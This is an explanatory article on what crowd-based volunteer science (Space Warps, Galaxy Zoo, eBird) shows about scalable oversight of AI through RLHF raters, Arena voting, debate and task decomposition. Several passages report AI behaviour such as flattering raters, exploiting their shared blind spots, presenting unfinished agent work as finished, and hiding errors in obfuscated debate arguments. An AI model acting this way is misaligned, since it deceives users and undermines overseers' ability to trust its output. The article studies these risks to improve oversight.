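# What mass volunteer science reveals about supervising AI with many non-expert overseers

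## What is mass volunteer science, and why compare it with supervising AI?

Volunteer science, or citizen science, is research in which members of the public, mostly unpaid and untrained, collect or classify data. *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (Marshall, Lintott and Fletcher, 2015) traces it to 1715, when the astronomer Edmond Halley asked people across England to observe a total solar eclipse to refine estimates of the size of the Moon's shadow. The web turned it into a mass activity. In 2007 astronomers launched Galaxy Zoo, which put galaxy images online and invited anyone to sort them by shape. Volunteers worked through about a million galaxies, and Zooniverse, the website that grew out of the project, now hosts projects on subjects ranging from penguin colonies to handwritten notebooks.

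Companies that build AI systems also depend on the judgments of many ordinary people. They pay raters to compare or check AI answers, and they use the results to train and test their systems. (A rater is anyone who judges an item, whether a volunteer looking at a galaxy or a worker comparing two AI answers.) Several proposals for supervising more capable AI would rely even more on non-expert raters. Volunteer projects have measured what untrained crowds get right and what they miss for nearly two decades, so their records offer a way to test those proposals.

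### One image, from upload to verdict

In the study *Cosmic Collisions I* (2026), Zooniverse volunteers classified distant galaxies by their visible shape. Each volunteer first chose one of five labels: disk, spheroid, irregular, point source or unclassifiable. If several labels fitted, the instructions were to pick the primary one. That choice determined the volunteer's path through a flowchart of five tasks. The tasks included choosing a secondary category and searching for particular features. The scheme was a simplified version of one that professional astronomers had used among themselves. Much of the design work in volunteer science consists of breaking an expert's judgment into questions that a stranger can answer in a minute or so.

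The same image then goes to other volunteers, who answer without seeing what the first one chose. The number of volunteers per image varies a good deal. In Galaxy Zoo's Cosmic Dawn project, described in *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), about 40 people judged each image. In *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies* (2026), a search for galaxies that lose their gas as they move through a cluster, the average was 10.4. Once an image has enough judgments, the software stops showing it, a step known as retirement. Many Cosmic Dawn images slightly exceeded the limit because several people could be judging the same image when the last vote came in.

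The next step is aggregation, which turns many raters' judgments of one item into a single answer or probability. The jellyfish project used the simplest method, the vote fraction. If 30 of 40 people choose "disk", the galaxy gets a score of 0.75 for that label. Scientists learn more from a fraction than from a majority verdict, because they can distinguish a score of 0.75 from a nearly unanimous 0.98. But the fraction is not yet a probability, and it may not measure what the designers intended. The project included a "problem" button for images too poor to classify, for example, but its team found no clear relation between how often people pressed it and image quality.

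More elaborate rules give some people's votes more weight than others'. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025), a survey of quality control in crowd projects, describes a Galaxy Zoo scheme in which about 5% of classifiers end up with almost no weight, so the project can discount careless guesses without banning anyone. A project can also measure skill directly by mixing in gold items, whose right answers it already knows, to train and test raters. Space Warps, a search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of galaxies behind them, planted simulated examples for this purpose.

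When an item remains doubtful or matters too much to leave to a vote, experts make the final ruling, which is called adjudication. eBird, a database to which birdwatchers send lists of the birds they have seen, provides the clearest public account of this process. Volunteers with local knowledge set a maximum expected count for each species at each time of year, and software compares every report with these limits. In Lubbock County, Texas, a report of eleven Chihuahuan Ravens exceeds the limit, and so does a report of a single Common Raven. A flagged record stays out of public view until a volunteer reviewer, usually an expert on the area's birds, has looked at the notes, photographs or recordings. The reviewer accepts the record or marks it "unconfirmed", and asks for stronger evidence for rarer birds. Some regions have only one or two reviewers, and their queue shows the newest records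 first by default, so older ones can wait a long time.

### How large the field is

Zooniverse, which the University of Minnesota runs jointly with the University of Oxford and Chicago's Adler Planetarium, passed one billion classifications in June 2026. More than 3 million volunteers in 160 countries have taken part in over 550 projects since 2007, according to Zooniverse's *One BILLION Classifications!* (2026). The same post estimates their total effort at around 2,000 years, which works out to about a minute per classification. Volunteers made more than 10 million classifications in March 2026 and as many again in April, according to Zooniverse's *10 million classifications for citizen science month* (2026). The University of Minnesota (2026) says the platform has contributed to more than 600 peer-reviewed papers.

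Nature recording projects have even more records, although a bird sighting and a galaxy label aren't directly comparable. eBird had received 1.3 billion records from more than 820,000 people by 2022, according to Down To Earth's *The remarkable rise of eBird*. Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026) reports that eBird reached 2 billion records in June 2025 and gained 140,000 new users that year. iNaturalist, where people post photographs of any wild organism, holds more than 300 million observations of over 550,000 species. Its order of work differs from Galaxy Zoo's. The app immediately suggests a name, and other users then confirm or refine it, according to iNaturalist's *A Community for Naturalists*.

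Averages for such crowds are misleading because a minority of volunteers makes most of the classifications. NASA counts 120 million classifications by 324,000 volunteers on its 31 Zooniverse projects since 2020, or about 370 each, but few volunteers are close to that average. The jellyfish project's 5,286 users made an average of 97.8 classifications each. Yet 2,197 of them classified fewer than ten galaxies, while 667 classified more than a hundred and supplied a large part of the total. Project organizers therefore have a lot of evidence about the skill of a few volunteers and almost none about most of the others.

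Even at this scale, volunteers are too slow to keep up with the data that new instruments will produce. The jellyfish project took about 18 months to get through 49,703 objects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science* (Fortson, Crowston and colleagues, 2024) compares the million galaxies of the first Galaxy Zoo with the billions that new telescopes will record. About a third of Zooniverse projects were using machine learning to help by the time of Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025). Volunteer science already has its own version of the problem that AI developers face, in which the amount of material to be judged grows faster than the number of people available to judge it.

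### How people supervise AI

A widely used way of turning human judgments into AI behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot writes two answers to the same request, and a rater marks the better one. Raters do this for many thousands of pairs. The developer then trains a second system, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a numerical score, and training adjusts the scores until the answers that people preferred tend to come out ahead. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

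1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the last stage the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

No person reads most of the answers in that last stage. The reward model scores them in place of the raters, and it tends to inherit the raters' mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that once an AI system is better at a task than the people rating it, training can reward answers that only look good, including misleading claims and flattery. Some newer methods train the AI directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, but they depend just as much on raters judging well.

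Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems that produce too much work, or work that is too difficult, for people to check unaided. Volume and difficulty are separate problems, but the term covers both. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer "amplified oversight" for using AI to help people judge difficult work, because "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight across a large number of items.

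Experts would help with both problems, but nobody can train them quickly. A developer can double an AI system's output by adding computers, while it takes years to double the number of people who can tell whether medical advice is sound, and fewer people qualify as the work gets harder. This shortage has led to interest in having non-experts do as much of the checking as they can.

An experiment by Jain and colleagues gives an idea of how much that is. They hired 475 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The participants used online research to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The test set held 1,918 sentences with known answers, and each sentence received about 5.5 usable ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and taking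 the majority vote raised this to 80.6%. An AI rater the team built for the same task reached 87.7%, but people were more accurate on the sentences where it was least confident.

The gain from voting is smaller than one might expect. If every rater had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that raters' errors are correlated. Some sentences may be hard for everyone, or the same misleading web page may turn up in everyone's search, and adding raters does not cancel the mistakes they share.

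### Counting hits and misses

A single accuracy figure leaves out a lot when the targets are rare. For example, a crowd might screen 10,000 items, of which 100 are real targets, such as galaxy images with an unusual feature or AI answers with a dangerous flaw. The counts below are invented.

| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd flags it | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Crowd passes it | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
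| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

This is a confusion matrix, a table of how often a rater (here the whole crowd) says yes or no when the truth is yes or no. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are real targets, here 1%. Completeness, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real targets that the search finds, here 90 out of 100 (90%). Purity, which they call precision, is the share of flagged items that are real targets, here 90 out of 288 (31%). The crowd's overall accuracy is 97.9%, which is lower than the 99% a rater would score by saying "no" to everything.

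Purity depends on the base rate as well as on skill. Write c for completeness, f for the share of non-targets that the crowd wrongly flags (2% in the table) and b for the base rate. Then

purity = cb / (cb + f(1 − b)).

With c and f unchanged, purity is 98% when half of all items are targets and about 4% when one in a thousand is. A crowd that looks reliable on a balanced test can therefore overwhelm its experts with false alarms when targets are rare in the real data. Holding c fixed is also optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

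Experts who adjudicate only the 288 flagged items do a small fraction of the work of reviewing all 10,000, and they can throw out the 198 false alarms, but they never see the ten targets that the crowd missed. eBird has a partial remedy for such misses. A photograph filed under the wrong species triggers no alarm if that species is common, so eBird lets any observer who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year report it by hand.

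### Likenesses and differences

The same arithmetic applies to classifying galaxies and judging AI answers. In both cases, a single judgment takes little effort, expert time is scarce, and raters differ widely in skill. Methods for finding good raters, combining votes of unequal reliability and saving experts for the cases that need them should therefore carry over to supervising AI, at least in part.

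One reason to doubt that they will is the difficulty of the tasks. *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence* (Rafner, Gajdacz and colleagues, 2021) ranks volunteer projects by "accessibility to contribution", the likelihood that an average layperson would add something of scientific value. Scientists can pick a task that scores well on this scale. AI developers have less choice because they need judgments on whatever their systems produce, and a long computer program is still hard to check when many people look at it.

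An AI may also adapt to the people judging it, whereas a galaxy doesn't change when volunteers vote on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the AI to raise its ratings. If raters share a tendency to miss some kind of error, bad answers containing that error will get good ratings, and training will push the AI towards giving them.

Some questions also have no right answer. Rafner and colleagues note that even image labelling rests on consensus, because no one can score a volunteer's answer objectively in the way a computer can score a solution to a mathematical puzzle. Still, a galaxy has an actual shape, and a sharper telescope can settle many arguments about it. There is no comparable way to settle how blunt an AI system should be with a grieving user, or whether its summary of a political dispute is fair. A rater who disagrees with the majority on such a question may simply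 hold different values, and a rule that gave that rater's vote less weight would silence a minority even though it looked like error correction.

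## Which proposals rely on many non-experts to judge AI?

Five kinds of scheme use non-experts to judge AI systems. People rate answers for use in training, vote in public on which of two answers is better, rate answers with the help of an AI assistant, judge a debate between two AIs, or check one small piece of a larger problem. Answer rating and public voting already run at large scale, while the rest exist mainly as research. The schemes differ in what raters see, what they must decide, how their judgments are combined into one result, and what must be true of the raters for that result to be reliable.

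### Rating answers for training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes back to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the usual procedure for chatbots in 2022. Companies often keep their ratings private, but OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, published its ratings, guidelines and software settings, so outsiders can follow each step of the process.

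*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, in 35 languages, and judged one another's messages. In the ranking task, a volunteer read a conversation up to some point and dragged two or more possible replies into order from best to worst. The guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. A reply that admitted to not knowing belonged below the correct replies and above the incorrect ones. Volunteers were supposed to ignore length and their own opinions. When labelling a single reply, they also had to research its claims and skip it if they couldn't tell whether it was right.

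The published settings required three rankings of each set of replies. The software merged them with a version of ranked pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987. The rule counts how many raters put each reply above each other reply, then accepts the results in order, starting with the largest majority. Suppose two raters choose the order A, B, C and one chooses B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, so the rule accepts those results first. A beats B by two to one, so the final order is A, B, C. If the majorities form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, the rule skips the result that would close it.

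The reward model then trains on pairs from the merged order. Four ranked replies yield six pairs, for example, and the training penalty for each pair is

−ln(1 / (1 + e^−(w − l))),

where w is the model's score for the reply that ranked higher and l is its score for the other. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the higher-ranked reply leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Training lowers the total penalty, which pushes the scores towards the raters' order. But a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict produce the same pair, so merging discards the information about disagreement that a Galaxy Zoo vote fraction preserves.

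OpenAssistant controlled quality mainly by having volunteers judge one another. Volunteers earned extra points when their replies ranked highly and could lose points when others marked their replies as spam. Moderators also had a private list, the "Trollboard", of the people who had attracted the most complaints. A volunteer who shares the crowd's mistakes will do well under this system, whereas planting gold items, which have known correct answers, could reveal those mistakes.

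OpenAssistant also departed from the usual procedure by having its volunteers rank replies written mostly by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's raters had ranked the output of the AI that the company was training. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this difference partly explained why their reward model improved their chatbots less consistently than OpenAI's had.

Preference rating works only if raters can recognise the better answer and have tastes similar to those of the people who will use the AI. OpenAssistant's contributors may not have met the second condition. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A small group of heavy contributors also supplied much of the data.

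A paid crowd can be even smaller. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that 143 people produced the 338,704 conversations in a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. That is an average of about 2,370 conversations per person, compared with 98 classifications per volunteer in the jellyfish galaxy search. One rater's habits can therefore visibly affect the data.

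### Voting in public

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in April 2023 as a research project run by LMSYS. A visitor types any request and receives answers from two AI models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers or pressing "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names.

Voters get no guidelines on what counts as better. Chiang and colleagues thought it would be hard to get so many people to apply one scoring scale consistently, so they asked for comparisons instead. The "both are bad" button is an exception. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that voters can pick a winner just by comparing the two answers, but to press this button they have to judge the answers against a standard they have in mind.

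Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Reward models use the same formula, but they score individual answers, while Arena gives each AI model a single score that covers all its answers. Turning the formula round gives the gap between the scores a and b of models A and B, where p is the chance that a voter prefers A:

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose A wins 75% of its votes against B, and B wins 75% against C. Each result implies a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. A should then lead C by about 2.2 points and win 90% of their contests, even if no voter has compared them. With real data, software looks for the scores that make all the recorded votes most likely.

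The calculation assumes that a single score can capture quality. If voters preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no set of scores could match all three results, and the ranking would be a compromise among them. This could happen if A were better at programming and C at poetry, and voters gave different pairs different kinds of tasks.

Chiang and colleagues also designed a rule for choosing which models to pair. It favours pairs where one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty, much as galaxy projects retire an image once they have enough judgments. The scoring then gives less weight to votes on frequently shown pairs, so those pairs don't dominate the ranking.

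The formula has no term for the individual voter, and Arena has no answer key for grading voters because they write their own questions. Chiang and colleagues proposed a partial check that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same two models and flags people whose votes are consistently unusual. This might catch someone trying to promote a particular model, but it might also flag an expert who notices errors that other voters miss.

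Open voting therefore depends on people judging the answers to their own questions well. Someone who asks for a short program can run it, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't test the answer and may judge it by how confident or well laid out it is. Arena can adjust its scores for style, according to its *FAQ*, but style is easier to measure than accuracy. Voters' questions also need to resemble the uses the ranking is meant to inform.

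The site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. By 2026 it had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users, and its sales were running at $100 million a year, according to Arena. Arena earns this money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard. Developers also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models. A vote can therefore affect how a company develops its next model as well as where its current one ranks.

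Arena gave up paired voting for its ranking of AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as web search. Each session gets a randomly chosen model, and the ranking compares how sessions with different models turn out. The first version, as Arena describes it, averaged five signals:

- whether the user finally approved of the work
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent successfully carried out corrections
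- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

The last two come from computer logs and need no human opinion. Arena updated the signals in November 2026. Approval is weaker evidence for a long task than for a short answer, because a user may never inspect most of the work. Arena notes that agents occasionally present incomplete work as finished, and a user who doesn't notice may well press "approve".

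### Rating with an AI assistant

When an AI knows more than its raters, one response is to give the raters an AI assistant. But if no one can check the final answers, it is hard to know whether the assistant helped.

Sandwiching tests ways for non-experts to supervise AI while experts can still check the results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces the idea to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and early question-answering experiments to Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022. The name refers to the AI's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts answer a question with the AI's help but without consulting an expert, and experts then score the answer. If the non-experts come close to the experts' answers, the method of assistance might also work on questions that are beyond the experts.

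The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues has a similar structure, though its known answers came from high-quality human raters who were not necessarily subject experts. Its assistant split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers made ten versions that showed participants different parts of this work. Some participants saw only search results and quotations, while others also saw the assistant's verdict and its confidence. Participants could rate a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. The researchers reduced these ratings to "accurate" and "inaccurate" before taking a majority vote.

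Other assistants criticise an answer instead of researching it. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, points out possible flaws in code for a human rater to consider. Such critics sometimes invent problems, as Elasky and colleagues note, so the rater has to check the criticism as well as the code.

All these designs need people who can use good advice and reject bad advice on a subject they don't know well. In a sandwiching experiment, experts check at the end whether the participants did this. Once the AI surpasses the experts, nobody can check, and developers would have to assume that what worked on easier questions still works.

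### Judging a debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge, who reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The verdict can serve as the reward in training. They hoped each AI would expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would miss alone.

The debate format varies. Some experiments assign each AI a side, even if it would not have chosen that answer. Elasky and colleagues instead let one AI, the proposer, solve a problem and defend its solution, while a second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Each writes two speeches without seeing the other's speech from the same round, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI.

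Judges also start with different amounts of information. In some experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, and they helped partly by quoting from it. The judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had to help them check material they already had.

In the standard debate design, one judge gives one verdict. A developer could poll a hundred people on the same debate, but they would all read the same speeches, so one persuasive falsehood could mislead most of them.

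Debate requires judges who can follow the argument and treat each speech as a set of claims to check. Elasky and colleagues warn against judges who only summarise each side's speeches. They also worry more about wrongly approved answers than wrongly rejected ones, because rewarding flawed reasoning teaches an AI that the flaw is acceptable, while wrongly rejecting an answer only withholds a reward.

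A dishonest AI might hide a mistake in an argument too long for even a careful judge to check, which theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a modified form of debate to reduce this risk.

In recent work on debate, Elasky and colleagues used weaker AI models instead of lay judges. In one setup, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged arguments by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes experiments cheaper, but people may be persuaded by different things than AI judges are.

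### Splitting up the question

Galaxy Zoo turned an expert's judgment into a flowchart of simple questions, and some researchers hope to do the same for judging the work of advanced AI. Recursive task decomposition, a 2021 method from Jeff Wu and colleagues, repeatedly splits a difficult task into smaller ones until each is easy enough for a person to judge directly. For example, no rater has to read an entire book to help check its summary. One might compare a chapter with its summary, while another checks the summary of the whole book against the chapter summaries.

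The pieces then have to be put back together, and errors can build up. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 steps, and a rater judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 judgments are correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Extra raters on every step would help but would add work. The method also assumes that any flaw will be visible within a single piece. A plan can fail because two reasonable steps conflict, and someone who sees only one of them can't notice the conflict.

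*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes dividing the possible answers among specialists, none of whom needs to be able to answer the whole question. For a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis, the system picks one option at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

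A "no" rules out only one option, yet many of them together are enough to estimate how often an AI is right. Let K be the number of options, A the AI's true accuracy and q the share of ruled-out options that the AI avoided choosing. A correct AI answer always avoids the ruled-out option, assuming the specialist was right. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the system chose the option at random. So

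q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1), and therefore A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. At that accuracy, about 386 ruled-out options give as precise an estimate as 100 known correct answers. The specialists have to be very reliable because the formula magnifies their mistakes. If their errors shift the measured avoidance rate by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy shifts by three points with four options and by nine with ten.

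### Human and AI raters in 2026

Lay raters are only one source of training signals. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward an AI for passing an automatic test. Where no such test exists, as in creative writing or experimental design, they rely heavily on ratings from human experts, AI or both, according to Elasky and colleagues. AI ratings have been an established alternative since 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model compares answers using written principles. AI raters are cheaper and faster than human raters, but other AIs can learn to exploit their weaknesses, and people often still write the criteria.

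Jain and colleagues tested a way to divide the work between an AI rater and human raters. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with its most common verdict. The researchers accepted that verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the human raters' majority vote. The human vote decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15%. Under such a rule, human raters see mostly doubtful cases and never see the errors that the AI makes confidently.

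The more ambitious methods seem to have little documented use in commercial development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable-oversight protocols in production. These protocols are meant for supervising AI that may outperform its overseers, so the use of ordinary preference rating doesn't contradict the claim. Laboratories may also use methods they have not made public.

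Bodkin and colleagues are at least as concerned about volume. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says Anthropic has reached a stage of AI adoption at which software reviews the code automatically and people step in only for exceptions. Automatic review is replacing trained engineers, who can no longer read everything the AI produces. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on extending human oversight to this much AI output. They propose auditing a sample of the work by questioning the engineers responsible for it, which would leave no role for a crowd of non-experts.

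## How do projects find out how good each volunteer is?

Reward models, public rankings and debate verdicts depend on people judging well, but most of these schemes don't directly measure how well each person judges. Many volunteer projects measure this by mixing gold items, whose answers they already know, with real ones and recording each volunteer's results.

The best-documented example is Space Warps, a search for gravitational lenses. A lens is a galaxy or group of galaxies whose gravity makes an object behind it appear as an arc, a ring or several separate images. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the first search, which covered 160 square degrees of sky photographed by the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope. The team cut the photographs into about 430,000 overlapping tiles, and about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months.

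The team expected only about 100 lenses in the whole survey, or one in every 4,300 tiles. The average volunteer classified 263 survey tiles and so would probably never see a real lens. Without gold items, the team could hardly have distinguished a skilled volunteer from someone who skipped past everything.

### Simulated lenses on real images

Volunteers clicked on anything that looked like a lensed object, or moved on to the next tile if they saw nothing. Some tiles contained a simulated lens. Others were "duds", real tiles that experts had inspected and found to contain no lens.

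A companion paper by More, Verma and colleagues (2015), also titled *Space Warps*, explains how the team made the simulations. They picked a massive galaxy or group of galaxies in the survey, estimated its mass from its brightness and placed an imaginary galaxy or quasar (the bright core of a distant galaxy) behind it. Software calculated how gravity would distort the light. The team then blurred the result to match the telescope's images and added it to the real photograph.

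The real background mattered because volunteers who could recognise a gold item by its surroundings might score well without learning what lenses look like. For the same reason, every new survey needs its own gold items. Judging by complaints that volunteers tagged in the project's forum, about 5% of the simulations looked unrealistic, for example because the arcs were too far apart for such a small galaxy.

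The tutorial told volunteers that some tiles were tests, but they learned which ones only after answering, when a message congratulated them or pointed out the mistake. To get credit for a simulated lens, they had to click close to the arc, so a lucky click elsewhere on the tile didn't count.

Gold items made up 40% of the first 20 tiles, about 30% of the next 20, 20% of the 20 after that and 10% from then on. On average, a volunteer's first 60 tiles included nine simulated lenses and nine duds. The team never let the rate fall to zero because it wanted volunteers to stay alert. Seeing so many simulated lenses could lead volunteers to mark lenses that weren't there, so the site displayed the current rate of simulations and kept reminding them that real lenses are rare.

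The 3,381 tiles that the crowd picked out in the first round went into a second, where one tile in three was now a test and the team made the gold items harder. The first duds had excluded anything that resembled a lens, such as a spiral arm or a pair of merging galaxies. For the second round, the team took its duds from the lookalikes that had fooled the crowd and dropped the most obvious simulated lenses.

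### From test results to a skill score

Space Warps records the share of simulated lenses each volunteer catches and the share of duds they correctly pass over. It needs both figures because someone who clicks on every tile will catch nearly every lens. The two figures fill in the volunteer's confusion matrix, which determines how much their votes count.

The project still uses this system in its search of images from the Euclid space telescope, where volunteers have made more than 4.5 million classifications of 300,000 objects. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, give the formula for each figure:

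skill = (1 + k) / (2 + n),

where n is the number of gold items of that kind the volunteer has seen and k is the number the volunteer got right. A newcomer starts at 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Someone who has caught eight of nine simulated lenses scores 9/11, or 82%, slightly below the raw 89%.

Scores based on so few items are rough. A volunteer who would catch 80% of simulated lenses in the long run will usually catch six to nine of the first nine, which gives a score from 64% to 91%. More gold items would narrow that range, but each one takes the place of a real image.

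A project can also pool everyone's results into one score for the whole crowd. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science*, tried this with 769 volunteers who graded possible lenses from Euclid as definite, probable, possible or not a lens. The project had only 13 gold results by which to judge the typical volunteer. A pooled score based on 2,000 gold classifications worked quickly on clear non-lenses and about as well as individual scores on doubtful cases. But individual scores led to confident verdicts much sooner on the definite lenses, which astronomers most wanted to find.

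Volunteers who classify more images tend to have higher scores, partly because they learn from the feedback. The formula also starts everyone at 0.5, so the score of someone who was good from the beginning will rise as results come in, even if their skill doesn't change. Holloway and colleagues note that the observed link between experience and skill combines the two effects.

### Simulated planets

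Planet Hunters TESS uses the same approach to look for planets around other stars. NASA's TESS satellite records the brightness of stars, and a planet that passes in front of its star causes a small dip, called a transit. In the project's first two years, more than 22,000 volunteers searched graphs of these recordings and marked any dips they saw (Eisner, Barragán and colleagues, 2020, *Planet Hunters TESS II*). The team added simulated transits to between one and two thousand real recordings from each of the 26 sectors of sky. Graphs with simulated transits made up 30% of a volunteer's first ten, falling to 1% by the hundredth.

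In Space Warps, every simulated lens counts equally towards a volunteer's score, whereas Planet Hunters adjusts for difficulty. If r is the share of volunteers who found a particular simulated transit, finding it adds 3/r points to a volunteer's score and missing it subtracts 2r. For a transit that only 20% of people found, a volunteer gains 15 points for finding it and loses 0.4 for missing it. For one that 90% found, the gain is 3.3 points and the loss is 1.8. The scheme can therefore distinguish people who find faint signals from people who find only the obvious ones.

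Volunteers also lose points for marking places where the team planted no simulated transit. Some of those marks could be correct, because any star might have an undiscovered planet. Eisner and colleagues say they couldn't use simulated data to work out a false-alarm rate because Planet Hunters has no recordings that it knows to be free of transits. The project can therefore measure how often volunteers miss transits much better than how often they mark transits that aren't there.

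### The lenses that the crowd missed

The Space Warps crowd caught about 90% of the simulated lenses and raised very few false alarms on images known to contain no lens. But the team had discarded simulations that were likely to be hard to spot, partly because volunteers can't learn from a lens they can't see. Marshall and colleagues warned that the crowd would probably find a smaller share of real lenses.

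Two computer programs had already searched the same survey, so More and colleagues could check the volunteers' results against theirs. They took the 59 most certain lenses from the programs' searches and counted how many the volunteers had picked out in the first round.

| Lenses | Number | Share the crowd found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | about 5,700 | about 90% |
| Known, from the program ArcFinder | 26 | about 80% |
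| Known, from the program RingFinder | 33 | about 55% |
| All known lenses | 59 | about 65% |

With only 59 lenses, luck could easily move the result by about six percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

Most of the lenses that volunteers missed had faint arcs close to a bright galaxy. RingFinder could detect these because it subtracted the galaxy's light before looking for arcs, while the volunteers saw the galaxy at full brightness. About half of the 15 lenses that RingFinder found and volunteers missed were hard for anyone to see in the volunteers' images. The other half showed faint blue smudges that the researchers thought people should have noticed.

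More and colleagues looked for another cause and found that too few skilled volunteers had voted on the missed lenses. These lenses had received about as many votes overall as other tiles, and their position on the tile made no clear difference. The skilled volunteers who saw them had mostly voted "lens", but a larger number of less skilled volunteers had voted against. When the researchers kept only the votes that carried the most weight and lowered the threshold for accepting a lens, the share of lenses found rose to about 80%, but so did the number of false alarms.

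The gold items had revealed only one of these two weaknesses. Marshall and colleagues found that about 60% of the simulated lenses that the crowd missed had also suffered from a run of votes from unskilled volunteers. But the team had removed the faintest arcs from the test, so the simulations could not show how badly people did on them.

The known lenses aren't a perfect test either, because they over-represent the kinds of lens the two programs were good at finding. The volunteers also discovered 59 new candidates that both programs had missed, 29 of them promising. One had a red arc, although the arcs in the training images were mostly blue, and others were fainter or more compact than any of the simulations. So people can recognise things that differ from their training examples, but a gold score doesn't measure how often they will.

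Planet Hunters shows a similar pattern. Its volunteers found most simulated transits whose signal was at least 7.5 times as strong as the noise. The project never showed simulations with a ratio below 4, and its original minimum was 7. Among real planet candidates that the TESS team had already identified, the crowd's 500 top-ranked stars per sector included 85% of those at least four times as wide as Earth, 51% of those three to four times as wide, and under 40% of those less than twice as wide. Smaller planets cause weaker dips in starlight, and most volunteers missed real signals with a ratio below about 3.5, a range the simulations did not cover.

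### Harder gold items

Later Space Warps searches tested volunteers on a wider range of images. For a survey by Japan's Subaru telescope, *Crowdsourced lens finding with Space Warps* (2020) describes a gold set of about 12,000 simulated lenses and 52 real ones. About 40% were "hard", and in many of those the lensed object was impossible to see. Volunteers who found a hard lens got extra praise, while those who missed one got no message, to avoid discouraging them. The team also wanted the simulations to cover as many kinds of lens as possible, even if rare kinds appeared more often than they do in nature.

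The team now added versions of each image in which software had removed the central galaxy's light, to make faint arcs easier to see. The galaxy's glare had hidden many of these arcs in the first search, and the change followed a recommendation from earlier Space Warps work.

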